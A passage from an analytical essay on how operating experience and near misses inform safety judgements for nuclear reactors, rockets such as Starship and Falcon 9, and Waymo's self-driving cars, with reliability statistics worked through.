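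Almost the same thing had happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and a misleading gauge reading led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at low power, and after about 20 minutes the operators noticed the open valve and closed another valve behind it.

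Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in a memo that operators needed clearer instructions. The warning never reached the plants. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, concluded that heeding it could have prevented the accident. The commission also counted nine earlier cases of relief valves sticking open at the company's plants. The company had not told its customers about them.

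One of those failures happened at Three Mile Island, a year before the accident. Engineers responded by installing a light in the control room, but it showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed. The light added to the confusion during the accident.

*Three Mile Island*, Rogovin and Frampton's report of a separate inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists eleven incidents and warnings between 1971 and 1978. Even a warning that reached the plant might not have been passed on. The people there who screened reports from other reactors had no nuclear background, their summaries could take months to reach the training department, and trainers held only one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

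### Who reads the reports

In December 1979 the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards across the industry. Its staff soon began screening event reports from every plant and sending all the plants recommendations based on the significant ones. When the institute's inspectors visit a plant, they check whether it has acted on the recommendations. Babcock & Wilcox's customers had not received the warning, and they had no one to check that they used it.

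Plants must also send the NRC a licensee event report after certain events, such as the loss of a safety system. These reports are public, unlike airlines' confidential reports.

In 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, a review committee urged the NRC to analyse precursors with the methods it used to predict accidents. The NRC took up the idea after the accident and set up a programme that scores events by how close they came to damaging a reactor core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works.

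### Scoring an event

Analysts start with a computer model of the plant. The model traces what could follow a disturbance such as a power cut, with a branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. Each path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core, and analysts calculate each path's probability from how often pumps, valves and people fail.

If there has been a disturbance, the analysts enter it into the model as a certainty, along with any equipment that failed. They then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, which is called the conditional core damage probability. A probability of one in 1,000 means that, if the model is right, about one in 1,000 such events would damage the core.

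A fault may also lie dormant without causing a disturbance. In that case, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was present:

added probability = (core damage rate with the fault − normal rate) × time

The NRC calls a dormant fault a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. The threshold for disturbances can be higher, because the NRC wants to leave out routine shutdowns. The NRC did not count a March 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana as a precursor, because the estimated probability of core damage was six in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million.

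Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screeners set aside 141 of them, and analysts studied the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Nine of the 24 were precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth precursor that no plant had reported.

One of the ten was a relief valve at the South Texas Project that operators could not open by hand. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) traces the fault to an electrical connection that had been loose since a repair in November 2021 and went unnoticed until a test in October 2024. If the steam generators lose their water supply, operators can open a relief valve and pump cold water through the core. Either of the plant's two relief valves is enough, but the second was out of use for tests and maintenance for about 36 hours of the year analyzed. Those hours were 0.4% of the year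 and contributed about 13% of the faulty valve's score.

| Source of risk | Added probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Valve fault, from the NRC's plant model | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Valve fault combined with fires | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Six other events that overlapped with the valve fault | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | About 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The NRC's model of the plant left out fires, so the analysts used the plant's own study. That study estimated the chance of core damage from fire at 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and at 1.78 times that with the valve out of action, an increase of 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

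The valve fault was classed as a precursor only when the analysts considered more than their model of that one fault. The NRC also counts at most one year of exposure, although this fault lasted three. Counting all three years would have roughly tripled the first figure in the table and put it over the threshold by itself.

### What the scores add up to

The NRC publishes a list of every event that scored at least one in 1,000, except Three Mile Island, which it leaves out because the core was damaged. The list has 41 events from 1969 to 1979, and their scores add up to 1.0. If the scores are right, we would expect about one core melt from events like these, and the industry had one, at Three Mile Island.

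Predictions at the time were far lower. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by the end of 1979, so by that estimate the expected number of core melts was at most 0.025. The precursors imply a risk about 40 times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from events before the accident, so in principle engineers could have seen that the prediction was too optimistic without waiting for a core to melt.

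That conclusion needs some caution. Two events account for 0.7 of the total: a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. The NRC scored early events with simplified calculations that may have exaggerated some risks, and adding scores can count the same danger twice. But even a tenth of the total would be four times what the 1975 study implied.

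Scores can also be too low. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored one in 1,000, the lowest score that qualifies for the list. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, when a valve stuck open for the tenth time and the core melted. If the risk had been one in 1,000 each time, the chance of a melt in ten events would have been about 1%. The ten events differed, and Davis-Besse's was milder because the plant was running at low power. Still, a melt within ten events suggests that the score understates how easily operators could misread that gauge.

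### Whether the programmes made reactors safer

The list has far fewer events after 1979, with 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s, one from 2002 and none since. The scores of these 16 events add up to 0.06, although more reactors were operating than in the 1970s.

Changes in scoring can't easily explain such a large fall. The simplified early calculations may have made the 1970s look worse than they were, but early screening also missed some failures that would count today. The NRC concludes that safety appears to have improved significantly, and adds that precursor data should be only one input to that judgement.

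It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from studying precursors. After Three Mile Island, plants also changed their control rooms, retrained their operators and installed new equipment, and the NRC tightened its rules. These changes affected all American plants at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. The institute also keeps most of its plant evaluations confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the plants that followed its advice most closely improved the most.

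Individual events are more informative. In February 1980, less than a year after Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River in Florida. An electrical fault had left about 70% of one set of instruments dead or unreliable. The operator decided he didn't know enough to justify turning off the emergency cooling, and left it on. The valve had failed again, which rules out better valves as the explanation for this outcome. Better training can probably explain it, but that training drew on the accident at Three Mile Island and not on the precursors before it.

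Salem, in New Jersey, is a better example of learning before an accident. In February 1983, both breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically failed to open, twice within days. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. The NRC then required all plants to improve the testing and maintenance of these breakers, and in 1984 it ordered extra protection in case a shutdown failed. No later event on the list involves the same failure. The failures at Salem clearly led to these changes, though nobody knows how many accidents the changes prevented.

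More recently, the improvement has levelled off. An earlier NRC annual report described a falling ten-year trend in precursors. Hunter counts 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, but finds no statistically significant trend within that decade. He takes this as a sign that the industry's risk is flat or falling.

The numbers are too small to support that firmly. If precursors had risen by almost a third, from 32 in the first five years to 42 in the second, the difference could easily have been chance. The count is also a poor guide to total risk, because two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the combined risk.

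### Davis-Besse in 2002

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the clearest warning before Three Mile Island, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. Inspectors also found problems that could have disabled some of those systems. The NRC later put the chance of core damage from the combined faults at six in 1,000, which is 6,000 times its threshold for a precursor.

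The acid had probably been corroding the lid for several years, and there were plenty of signs. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that NRC inspectors at the plant knew about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but didn't realise what they meant and didn't fully report them. The NRC also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer.

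Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the country's 95 reactors are in the top performance category and so receive only the basic level of inspection. Most of these ratings are probably deserved, but Davis-Besse also had a good rating while its lid was corroding.

Operating experience did eventually lead to the discovery. After another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they didn't need to. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002, and the two sides compromised on mid-February. The NRC based its decision partly on a risk estimate that, according to GAO, was flawed and too low. Even that estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepted.

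Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have shown in experiments how easily people draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a spacecraft project who had skipped some checks. One group read that the mission succeeded, another that a design flaw destroyed the spacecraft, and a third that the flaw appeared but luck saved the spacecraft. The third group rated the manager about as highly as the first group did, and well above the second group's rating.

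In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. This could be partly reasonable, since surviving a danger is weak evidence that it is small. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily believing the odds had changed.

A precursor score is a partial remedy, because a lucky outcome doesn't lower it. The NRC scored the Davis-Besse event at six in 1,000 even though the lid held. But someone must first recognise that an event is worth scoring, and the inspectors at Davis-Besse had not done so.

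### What the model leaves out

Engineers decide which events to score based on a prior idea of how accidents happen. In the 1970s, neither the relief valve at Three Mile Island nor the water-cleaning equipment that probably set off the accident was officially "safety-related". The plant's quality checks therefore didn't cover them, and its owner didn't systematically track their faults.

The NRC's models have slowly come to cover more hazards since then. Analysts began to include earthquakes for all dormant faults in 2018, and hurricanes and other high winds in 2020. Wind accounted for 59% of the plant model's score for the South Texas valve, so the same analysis a few years earlier would have given the fault less than half that score. Most of the models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, which analysts have to estimate separately. Screeners may also select any event they think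 could have led to core damage. This helps with gaps in the models, but only if an experienced reader sees the danger.

The worst gaps are shared causes of failure that nobody has considered. Downer points out that the safety case for the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011, rested on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators would fail independently. A model with those assumptions would have made the loss of a single generator look much less serious than it was.

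### Too few reactors to check the predictions

Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied to test a risk model by comparing its predictions with the number of core melts. He writes that even if all the reactors operating in 2011 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their record would have been about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Many modern risk assessments put the chance of a core melt at around one in 100,000 per reactor-year. By the 3/n rule, the 95 American reactors would have to run for more than 3,000 years without a melt to confirm that rate.

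Power reactors worldwide have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. Downer cites estimates from around the time of Fukushima that range from one in 1,300 to one in 3,600 reactor-years. The rate is lower now mainly because reactors have since run for many more years without another major core melt.

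At the rate predicted in 1975, one core melt would have been expected in 20,000 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there were three accidents, and the chance of at least that many is 8%. That is more than expected, but not enough to rule out the prediction. Counting Fukushima's three melts separately brings the total to five, and the chance of five or more independent melts is only 0.4%. That would be strong evidence against the prediction, but the three melts were not independent, because one tsunami caused them all.

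The 1975 study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one in that time was 22%, so the American record alone barely tests the prediction. Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for about 4,700 reactor-years without a core melt. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate is below about one per 1,600 reactor-years, which would still allow a core melt somewhere in the United States every 17 years on average.

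Anyone who leaves out Chernobyl should also leave out the years that reactors of the same design ran without an accident. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that those reactors were too different from others for the accidents to matter elsewhere. Downer replies that if an accident in one design is irrelevant to another, then so are the first design's accident-free years.

Precursors avoid part of this problem, because very different reactors use similar pumps, valves and generators. Hunter counts 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in the three years to 2024, equal to the highest three-year total on record. Plants can start improving their generators on that evidence decades before core melts could reveal a trend. But engineers can estimate how much safer the improvements make a reactor only with the same risk models that the accident record is too short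 to check.

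## Rockets: testing to failure and certifying crews on flight history

Rocket developers, unlike nuclear operators, can accept complete failures as a way to learn, as long as nobody is on board and the wreckage falls away from people. NASA could not test the Space Shuttle this way because it needed pilots, so two astronauts flew on its first launch in 1981. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and 14 astronauts died.

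SpaceX flew both of its large rockets, Starship and Falcon 9, without people at first. It has used Starship's flights mainly to find faults. NASA also treated Falcon 9's uncrewed flights as evidence that astronauts could ride the rocket.

### Starship

Starship consists of a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage that continues towards orbit. SpaceX wants to recover and reuse both. It builds vehicles quickly, launches them with many sensors and cameras, and changes the next ones according to what failed, instead of trying to settle every doubt on the ground. On each flight in the table below, it lost at least one stage earlier than planned.

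| Flight | What failed | What SpaceX changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2023 | Leaking propellant caught fire and cut off control of the booster's engines. The exhaust also tore up the concrete under the launch pad. | A stronger self-destruct system and a water-cooled steel plate under the pad |
| 2, November 2023 | A blocked filter starved the booster's engines of oxygen, and the upper stage caught fire while venting oxygen. | Better filtering, fewer leaks and more fire protection |
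| 7, January 2025 | Vibration stronger than in ground tests caused leaks and a fire in the upper stage. | New fuel lines, more vents and a gas system to suppress fires |
| 8, March 2025 | An engine on the upper stage failed, and propellants mixed and ignited. | Tighter joints and better drainage of propellant |
| 9, May 2025 | A part in the upper stage's fuel tank failed, and the stage lost control of its orientation. | A redesigned part |

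Some repairs did not work the first time. SpaceX changed the filtering hardware after the second flight, but a blocked filter still cut short the booster's return on the third.

New designs also brought new faults. On flights 4 to 6, the upper stage survived re-entry and came down under control in the Indian Ocean. SpaceX then introduced a second version of the stage and lost the first three it flew. The losses on flights 7 and 8 came at almost the same point in the ascent, but SpaceX traced them to different causes, so stopping the leaks that vibration had caused on flight 7 did not prevent the engine failure on flight 8. Flights 10 and 11 went well, and SpaceX then replaced the second version with a new one.

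Version 3 first flew in May 2026. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early, and others failed to run properly on the way back (Spaceflight Now, *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch*, 2026). In July the booster reached its target but hit the water hard. In September, after thirteen suborbital tests, Starship reached orbit for the first time. SpaceX had planned a flight of about ten hours (Wall, *SpaceX's next Starship launch will lift off on Sept. 22*, 2026) but ended it after three because one of the upper stage's engines had shut down during the ascent.

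Less than seven weeks later, on flight 15, the upper stage spent over 22 hours in space and released 26 satellites. The launch tower then caught the stage with its mechanical arms, a first for a Starship upper stage (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but it ran low on fuel during its return burn, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026), and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded.

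Starship can therefore do far more than it could three years ago, but nobody knows how reliable it is. None of the four flights of Version 3 went entirely to plan, and SpaceX has kept changing the vehicle. Accepting that uncertainty in order to improve the vehicle is reasonable while SpaceX is still looking for faults, but it would not be if anybody were on board.

### People outside the test

A failed test flight can hurt people who have nothing to do with it, so American law sets a different standard for their safety. According to GAO, a company must show that it can fly without endangering uninvolved people and property to get a launch licence from the FAA. It doesn't have to show that the rocket will work. Federal safety criteria limit expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches and set separate limits for individuals and aircraft.

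SpaceX must therefore show before flying that a failure will not hurt bystanders, but it can learn about everything else by flying. Starship's record can't replace that demonstration. At the legal limit, 15 flights would cause an average of 0.0015 casualties. Even if the real risk were a hundred times higher, 15 flights would still have about an 86% chance of hurting nobody.

Several flights did affect outsiders. The first flight scattered concrete and dust around the launch site and started a small fire in a state park. Debris from flight 7 fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a car, and controllers diverted or delayed airliners. Flight 8 disrupted about 240 airline flights by the FAA's count.

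Before flight 9, the FAA recalculated the danger using the recent failures. It then nearly doubled the length of the zone it closed to aircraft, to about 1,600 nautical miles, and required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours. This is a good use of operating experience, because a rocket that fails more often than expected should get a larger exclusion zone. But the larger zone also puts more of the burden of testing on airlines and their passengers.

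Catching a vehicle at the launch site brings it closer to people than dropping it in a remote ocean. For flight 15, SpaceX therefore planned to return the upper stage to the tower only if controllers had confirmed that the systems it needed for re-entry, landing and approach were working properly, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). Controllers could also bring it down early.

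### NASA's flight-history categories

A company that sells launches eventually has to persuade customers to put valuable payloads on its rocket. For robotic missions, NASA (2023) sorts rockets into three risk categories, largely by how often they have flown successfully. Category 1 rockets have little or no flight history. Category 2 requires a "demonstrated reliability" of 89%, and Category 3 requires 95%.

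NASA then requires a higher category for missions whose loss would matter more. The most important spacecraft, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, may fly only on Category 3 rockets. Cheaper missions may fly on Category 1 rockets or on ones that NASA has not certified. In 2022 NASA lost two small storm-watching satellites from its TROPICS mission when an inexpensive new rocket failed. NASA launched the other four on a different rocket the next year. Missions like these give new rockets some of the flight history they need before they can carry spacecraft as important as the Webb telescope.

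The reliability figures sound more certain than they are. A run of 14 straight successes is enough for 95%, because a rocket that fails one launch in 20 completes 14 in a row with probability

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

This gives only 50% confidence that the rocket is at least 95% reliable. Six straight successes give the same confidence that it is at least 89% reliable. The table below compares this 50% convention with the 95% confidence that engineers usually want for safety claims.

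| Straight successes | Reliability shown with 50% confidence | Reliability shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 61% |
| 7 | 91% | 65% |
| 14 | 95% | 81% |
| 59 | 98.8% | 95% |
| 807 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

NASA's figure is a sensible best guess. A rocket with 14 successes in 14 launches has a 94% chance of succeeding on the next, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior view. But a customer who needs 95% confidence that the rocket is at least 95% reliable would need to see 59 successes without a failure.

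The 95% standard is not exceptional either. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail, and that the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. That average includes many new rockets, so individual rockets may still have improved.

NASA examines a company's management, design, analysis and testing as well as its rocket's flight history, and it accepts fewer flights in exchange for closer review. Its current policy dates from 2008 and, according to NASA, runs until May 2028. Under that policy, a rocket can reach Category 3 with 14 straight successes, or with as few as three successful flights if NASA reviews the design and flight data in much more depth. This trade makes sense because neither kind of evidence is enough by itself. Three flights provide almost no evidence of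 reliability, and a rocket can fly 14 times without revealing a fault that a careful engineer would find on a drawing.

### Falcon 9 before astronauts

In June 2015 a Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the International Space Station broke up after a strut holding a helium tank inside its upper stage failed. That version of the rocket had flown 13 times without losing its main payload, one flight short of the run that NASA's convention equates with 95% reliability. The cargo capsule survived the breakup but hit the ocean because its software had no instruction to open the parachutes in such an emergency, so SpaceX added one.

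In September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad during fuelling for an engine test, destroying a satellite. Oxygen had become trapped in the outer layers of a helium tank and ignited. Nobody was hurt, but SpaceX planned to fuel the rocket with astronauts already on board. The accident therefore mattered a great deal for crewed flights, even though a record that counted only launches would leave it out.

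SpaceX developed a safer helium tank, and NASA required seven successful flights in the "crew configuration", with no major design changes between them, before astronauts could fly. The final version of the rocket, Block 5, first launched in May 2018. The launch succeeded, but NASA refused to count it toward the seven (Klotz, *First Falcon 9 Block 5 Doesn't Count For Commercial Crew Certification*). The rocket did not carry the new tank (Spaceflight Now, *New helium tank for SpaceX crew launches still waiting to fly*).

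NASA was right to exclude that flight. Helium tanks had been involved in both accidents, so a flight with the old tank was poor evidence about the part that most needed testing.

### What seven flights could show

NASA also required that the chance of a mission killing or permanently disabling a crew member be no more than one in 270. Seven successful flights were far too few to demonstrate this. They show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a launch failure is below about 35%. (The 3/n rule gives 43%, but it is a poor approximation when n is this small.) A rocket that failed one launch in ten would still have a 48% chance of completing all seven. SpaceX would have needed about 807 flights without a failure to demonstrate the NASA limit from flights alone.

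The two figures also measure different things. The seven flights tested the rocket for the few minutes of a launch, whereas the limit covers the whole mission, including the return to Earth and months docked at the station, where debris might hit the capsule. The mission could therefore exceed the limit even if the rocket never failed.

However, a crew can survive a launch failure. SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, has engines that can pull it away from a failing rocket. If one launch in 100 failed and the escape system saved the crew nine times out of ten, launches would kill a crew only once in 1,000 missions. But if the failure rate were 35%, the highest rate consistent with the record of seven flights, the escape system would have to work 99 times out of 100 just to bring the risk from launches down to one in 270.

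NASA therefore needed much other evidence. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) describes how SpaceX had to submit data for every requirement, pass a design review and complete its flight tests before NASA decided on certification. NASA also paid SpaceX about $34 million for additional parachute tests.

A ground test found a serious fault in Crew Dragon's escape system that a successful flight had not revealed. In March 2019 a Crew Dragon flew to the space station and back without astronauts. In April the same capsule exploded on a test stand as SpaceX prepared to fire the escape engines. A leaking valve had let propellant into the wrong pipe, and SpaceX replaced valves of that kind with seals that burst open only when the system is used. In January 2020 SpaceX deliberately shut down a Falcon 9's engines in flight, and its capsule escaped safely. That May, Crew Dragon carried two astronauts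 on its first crewed flight.

The estimate of the risk to the crew came from a model much like those nuclear engineers use. In 2018 GAO found that different parts of NASA planned to calculate it in different ways, which could give different results. In March 2020 NASA recorded that SpaceX met the limit, and in November it certified the system. GAO also asked NASA to write down what it had learned about using such a figure as a safety threshold, but NASA had not done so by August 2025.

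The shuttle's history is a good reason for caution about these models. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. Over the whole program, one flight in 68 ended in the loss of a shuttle.

Crew Dragon has flown too few missions for its record to confirm NASA's belief that the risk of losing a crew is below 0.4% per mission. *NASA's Management of Its Commercial Crew Program*, a report by the agency's inspector general, counts 12 crewed trips to the space station since certification. Twelve missions without a loss of crew show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 22% per mission. NASA's belief still rests almost entirely on analysis and tests.

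NASA chose Boeing's capsule, Starliner, alongside Crew Dragon, but it remains uncertified because of problems that appeared in its three flight tests. During the third, in 2024, several thrusters malfunctioned near the station with two astronauts on board. NASA was not confident enough in the capsule to risk the crew, so it kept them on the station and brought the capsule back empty. It landed safely. The failure was survivable because the astronauts could stay on the station and had another way home.

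### The failure in 2024

After the 2016 explosion, Falcon 9 flew more than 300 times before its next failure. Three hundred flights without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one launch in 100 fails. The next failure came in July 2024, when a sensor line on an upper stage cracked and leaked liquid oxygen, and the stage left its satellites in an orbit too low for them to survive.

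SpaceX found the cause, changed the upper stage and was flying again after 15 days, according to SpaceNews. NASA waited until the upper stage for its next crewed mission had been test-fired before confirming the schedule. SpaceX could move so quickly partly because the flight had carried only its own satellites. It also launches so often that it can soon see whether a repair works. By the middle of 2026, Falcon 9 had flown more than 600 times, including 50 missions for SpaceX's Starlink satellite network in the first five months of that year.

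Most of those flights used boosters that had flown before. A booster on its twentieth flight has the same design as a new one but more wear. The record is therefore strongest for boosters of an age that SpaceX has already flown many times. The upper stage is new on every flight, so a manufacturing fault can appear however long the record is.

### Whether failures teach more than successes

SpaceX's history suggests that failures are especially instructive, and *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) reached the same conclusion for the whole industry. The study covered more than 4,600 orbital launches, 426 of which failed, by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. It used a regression to estimate how an organisation's chance of failure changed with its number of past successes and failures.

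Organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail again, while past successes made little difference. The lessons of failure also lasted longer. A model described in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* implied that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

Madsen and Desai illustrate the difference with the shuttle. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. Three months later, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. NASA then suspended shuttle flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai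 recommends that organisations study small failures and near misses before a major accident happens, but he doesn't advise them to seek out failures.

The statistical result is weaker than it looks. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder ran the same type of regression on 1,000 sets of random data in which nobody learned anything, and it still produced statistically significant effects in most of them.

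Part of the problem comes from counting past failures. Suppose we group a random series of launches by the number of failures that came before. Each failure moves the next launch into a new group, so every group except possibly the last is a run of successes that ends in one failure. In each of these groups, the failure comes after the most past successes. The regression therefore associates past successes with a higher chance of failure, and past failures with a lower one, even when neither has any effect.

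Bennett and Snyder acknowledge that extra controls might reduce this distortion, and they did not reanalyse the launch data. When they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failures. Rocket companies may well learn from theirs, since a lost rocket leads to months of investigation, unlike many patient deaths. The finding is plausible, but the 89% and 34% figures are not reliable enough to base plans on.

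### Counting after the last change

Developers of other technologies can copy two parts of this approach. They can keep test failures away from people, as long as they first show that a failure will stay inside the test area, which is impossible for some kinds of failure. They can also freeze a design before counting successes towards a safety claim.

A company has to freeze its design to build up a record it can show a customer, but freezing too early leaves it with a long record for a mediocre system that might have improved quickly with further changes. SpaceX changed Falcon 9 repeatedly for eight years before NASA began counting flights. Starship's design is still changing, and NASA has contracted for a version of it to land astronauts on the Moon.

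Even without changing the design, a developer can get a clean run by luck if it can restart the count after each failure. A rocket with a constant one-in-ten chance of failure per launch needs an average of about 11 launches to achieve seven successes in a row. With a one-in-20 chance, it needs an average of about 21 launches to achieve 14 in a row. If the developer makes a change after each failure and counts only the flights since then, the final run will look like evidence that the last change worked, even if none of the changes had any effect. A regulator should therefore also examine the failures before the run and ask for evidence that the repairs removed their causes.

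## Self-driving cars: a learned system with a measured record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has built up an unusually detailed public safety record while continuing to change its software. SpaceX, by contrast, had to stop changing Falcon 9 before NASA would count its flights. Waymo's cars use machine learning to recognise what is around them and predict what other road users will do. Engineers can't establish that such software is safe by reading it, so researchers have long tried to work out how many miles of driving would be enough to show that it is.

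### 275 million miles

The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

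If the cars did kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulation and other tests, followed by pilot programmes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

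RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge by using conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is at least 100 times safer than the average human driver, perhaps because a simple backup system can stop it when the learned software goes wrong. For the remaining 10%, the method assumes the worst case, which is a car only slightly less safe than the average driver. Such a car has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so a clean record of that length cuts the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%. That is a quarter of RAND's mileage. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles to reach the same 5%.

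Ninety per cent confidence in a hundredfold improvement is hard to justify with any evidence gathered before road testing, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to do so needs more research. A single death also greatly weakens the argument. In one of their examples, the assessor with 90% confidence wants to show that the death rate is below about 0.4 per 100 million miles. After one death, that takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an observer who started with no particular view. This is because the method has to allow for the possibility that a car that achieved the improvement would be nearly perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car did not achieve it.

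### Why fewer takeovers don't prove safety

Test drivers take over from self-driving cars far more often than the cars crash, so takeovers provide much more data. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's takeovers and found the models useful for planning road tests. But they warn against treating a falling takeover rate as evidence of safety.

The takeover rate depends on the test driver as well as the car. Test drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the software improves, they may trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers could fall faster than dangerous situations do. A company that regulators judge by its takeover rate also has an incentive to lower that rate instead of making its cars safer.

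Even a reliable downward trend in the failure rate would not show that the latest update improved the system, because a reliability growth model keeps predicting improvement until the next failure.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes. The 95% intervals exclude any uncertainty in the human crash rate.

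| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These results are far too strong to be luck, so the main question is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo's staff take the human figures from police reports and traffic data for the counties where its cars operate. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

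The comparison still doesn't account for time of day, because the traffic data can't be broken down that way, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the table doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a new one. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared its cars with newer human-driven ones and found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries over 25.3 million Waymo miles.

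Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to judge its death rate. It has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND's method requires if there are no deaths. But in January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo could hardly have prevented that, but RAND's method counts deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required mileage to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million.

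Waymo can cover those distances, because it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. If its cars have 80% fewer deaths per mile than the national average, they have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths. RAND's 11 billion miles were for detecting an improvement of only 20%, and a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. But the national average is a poor benchmark for city streets, so Waymo would also need a local one.

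### What other researchers found

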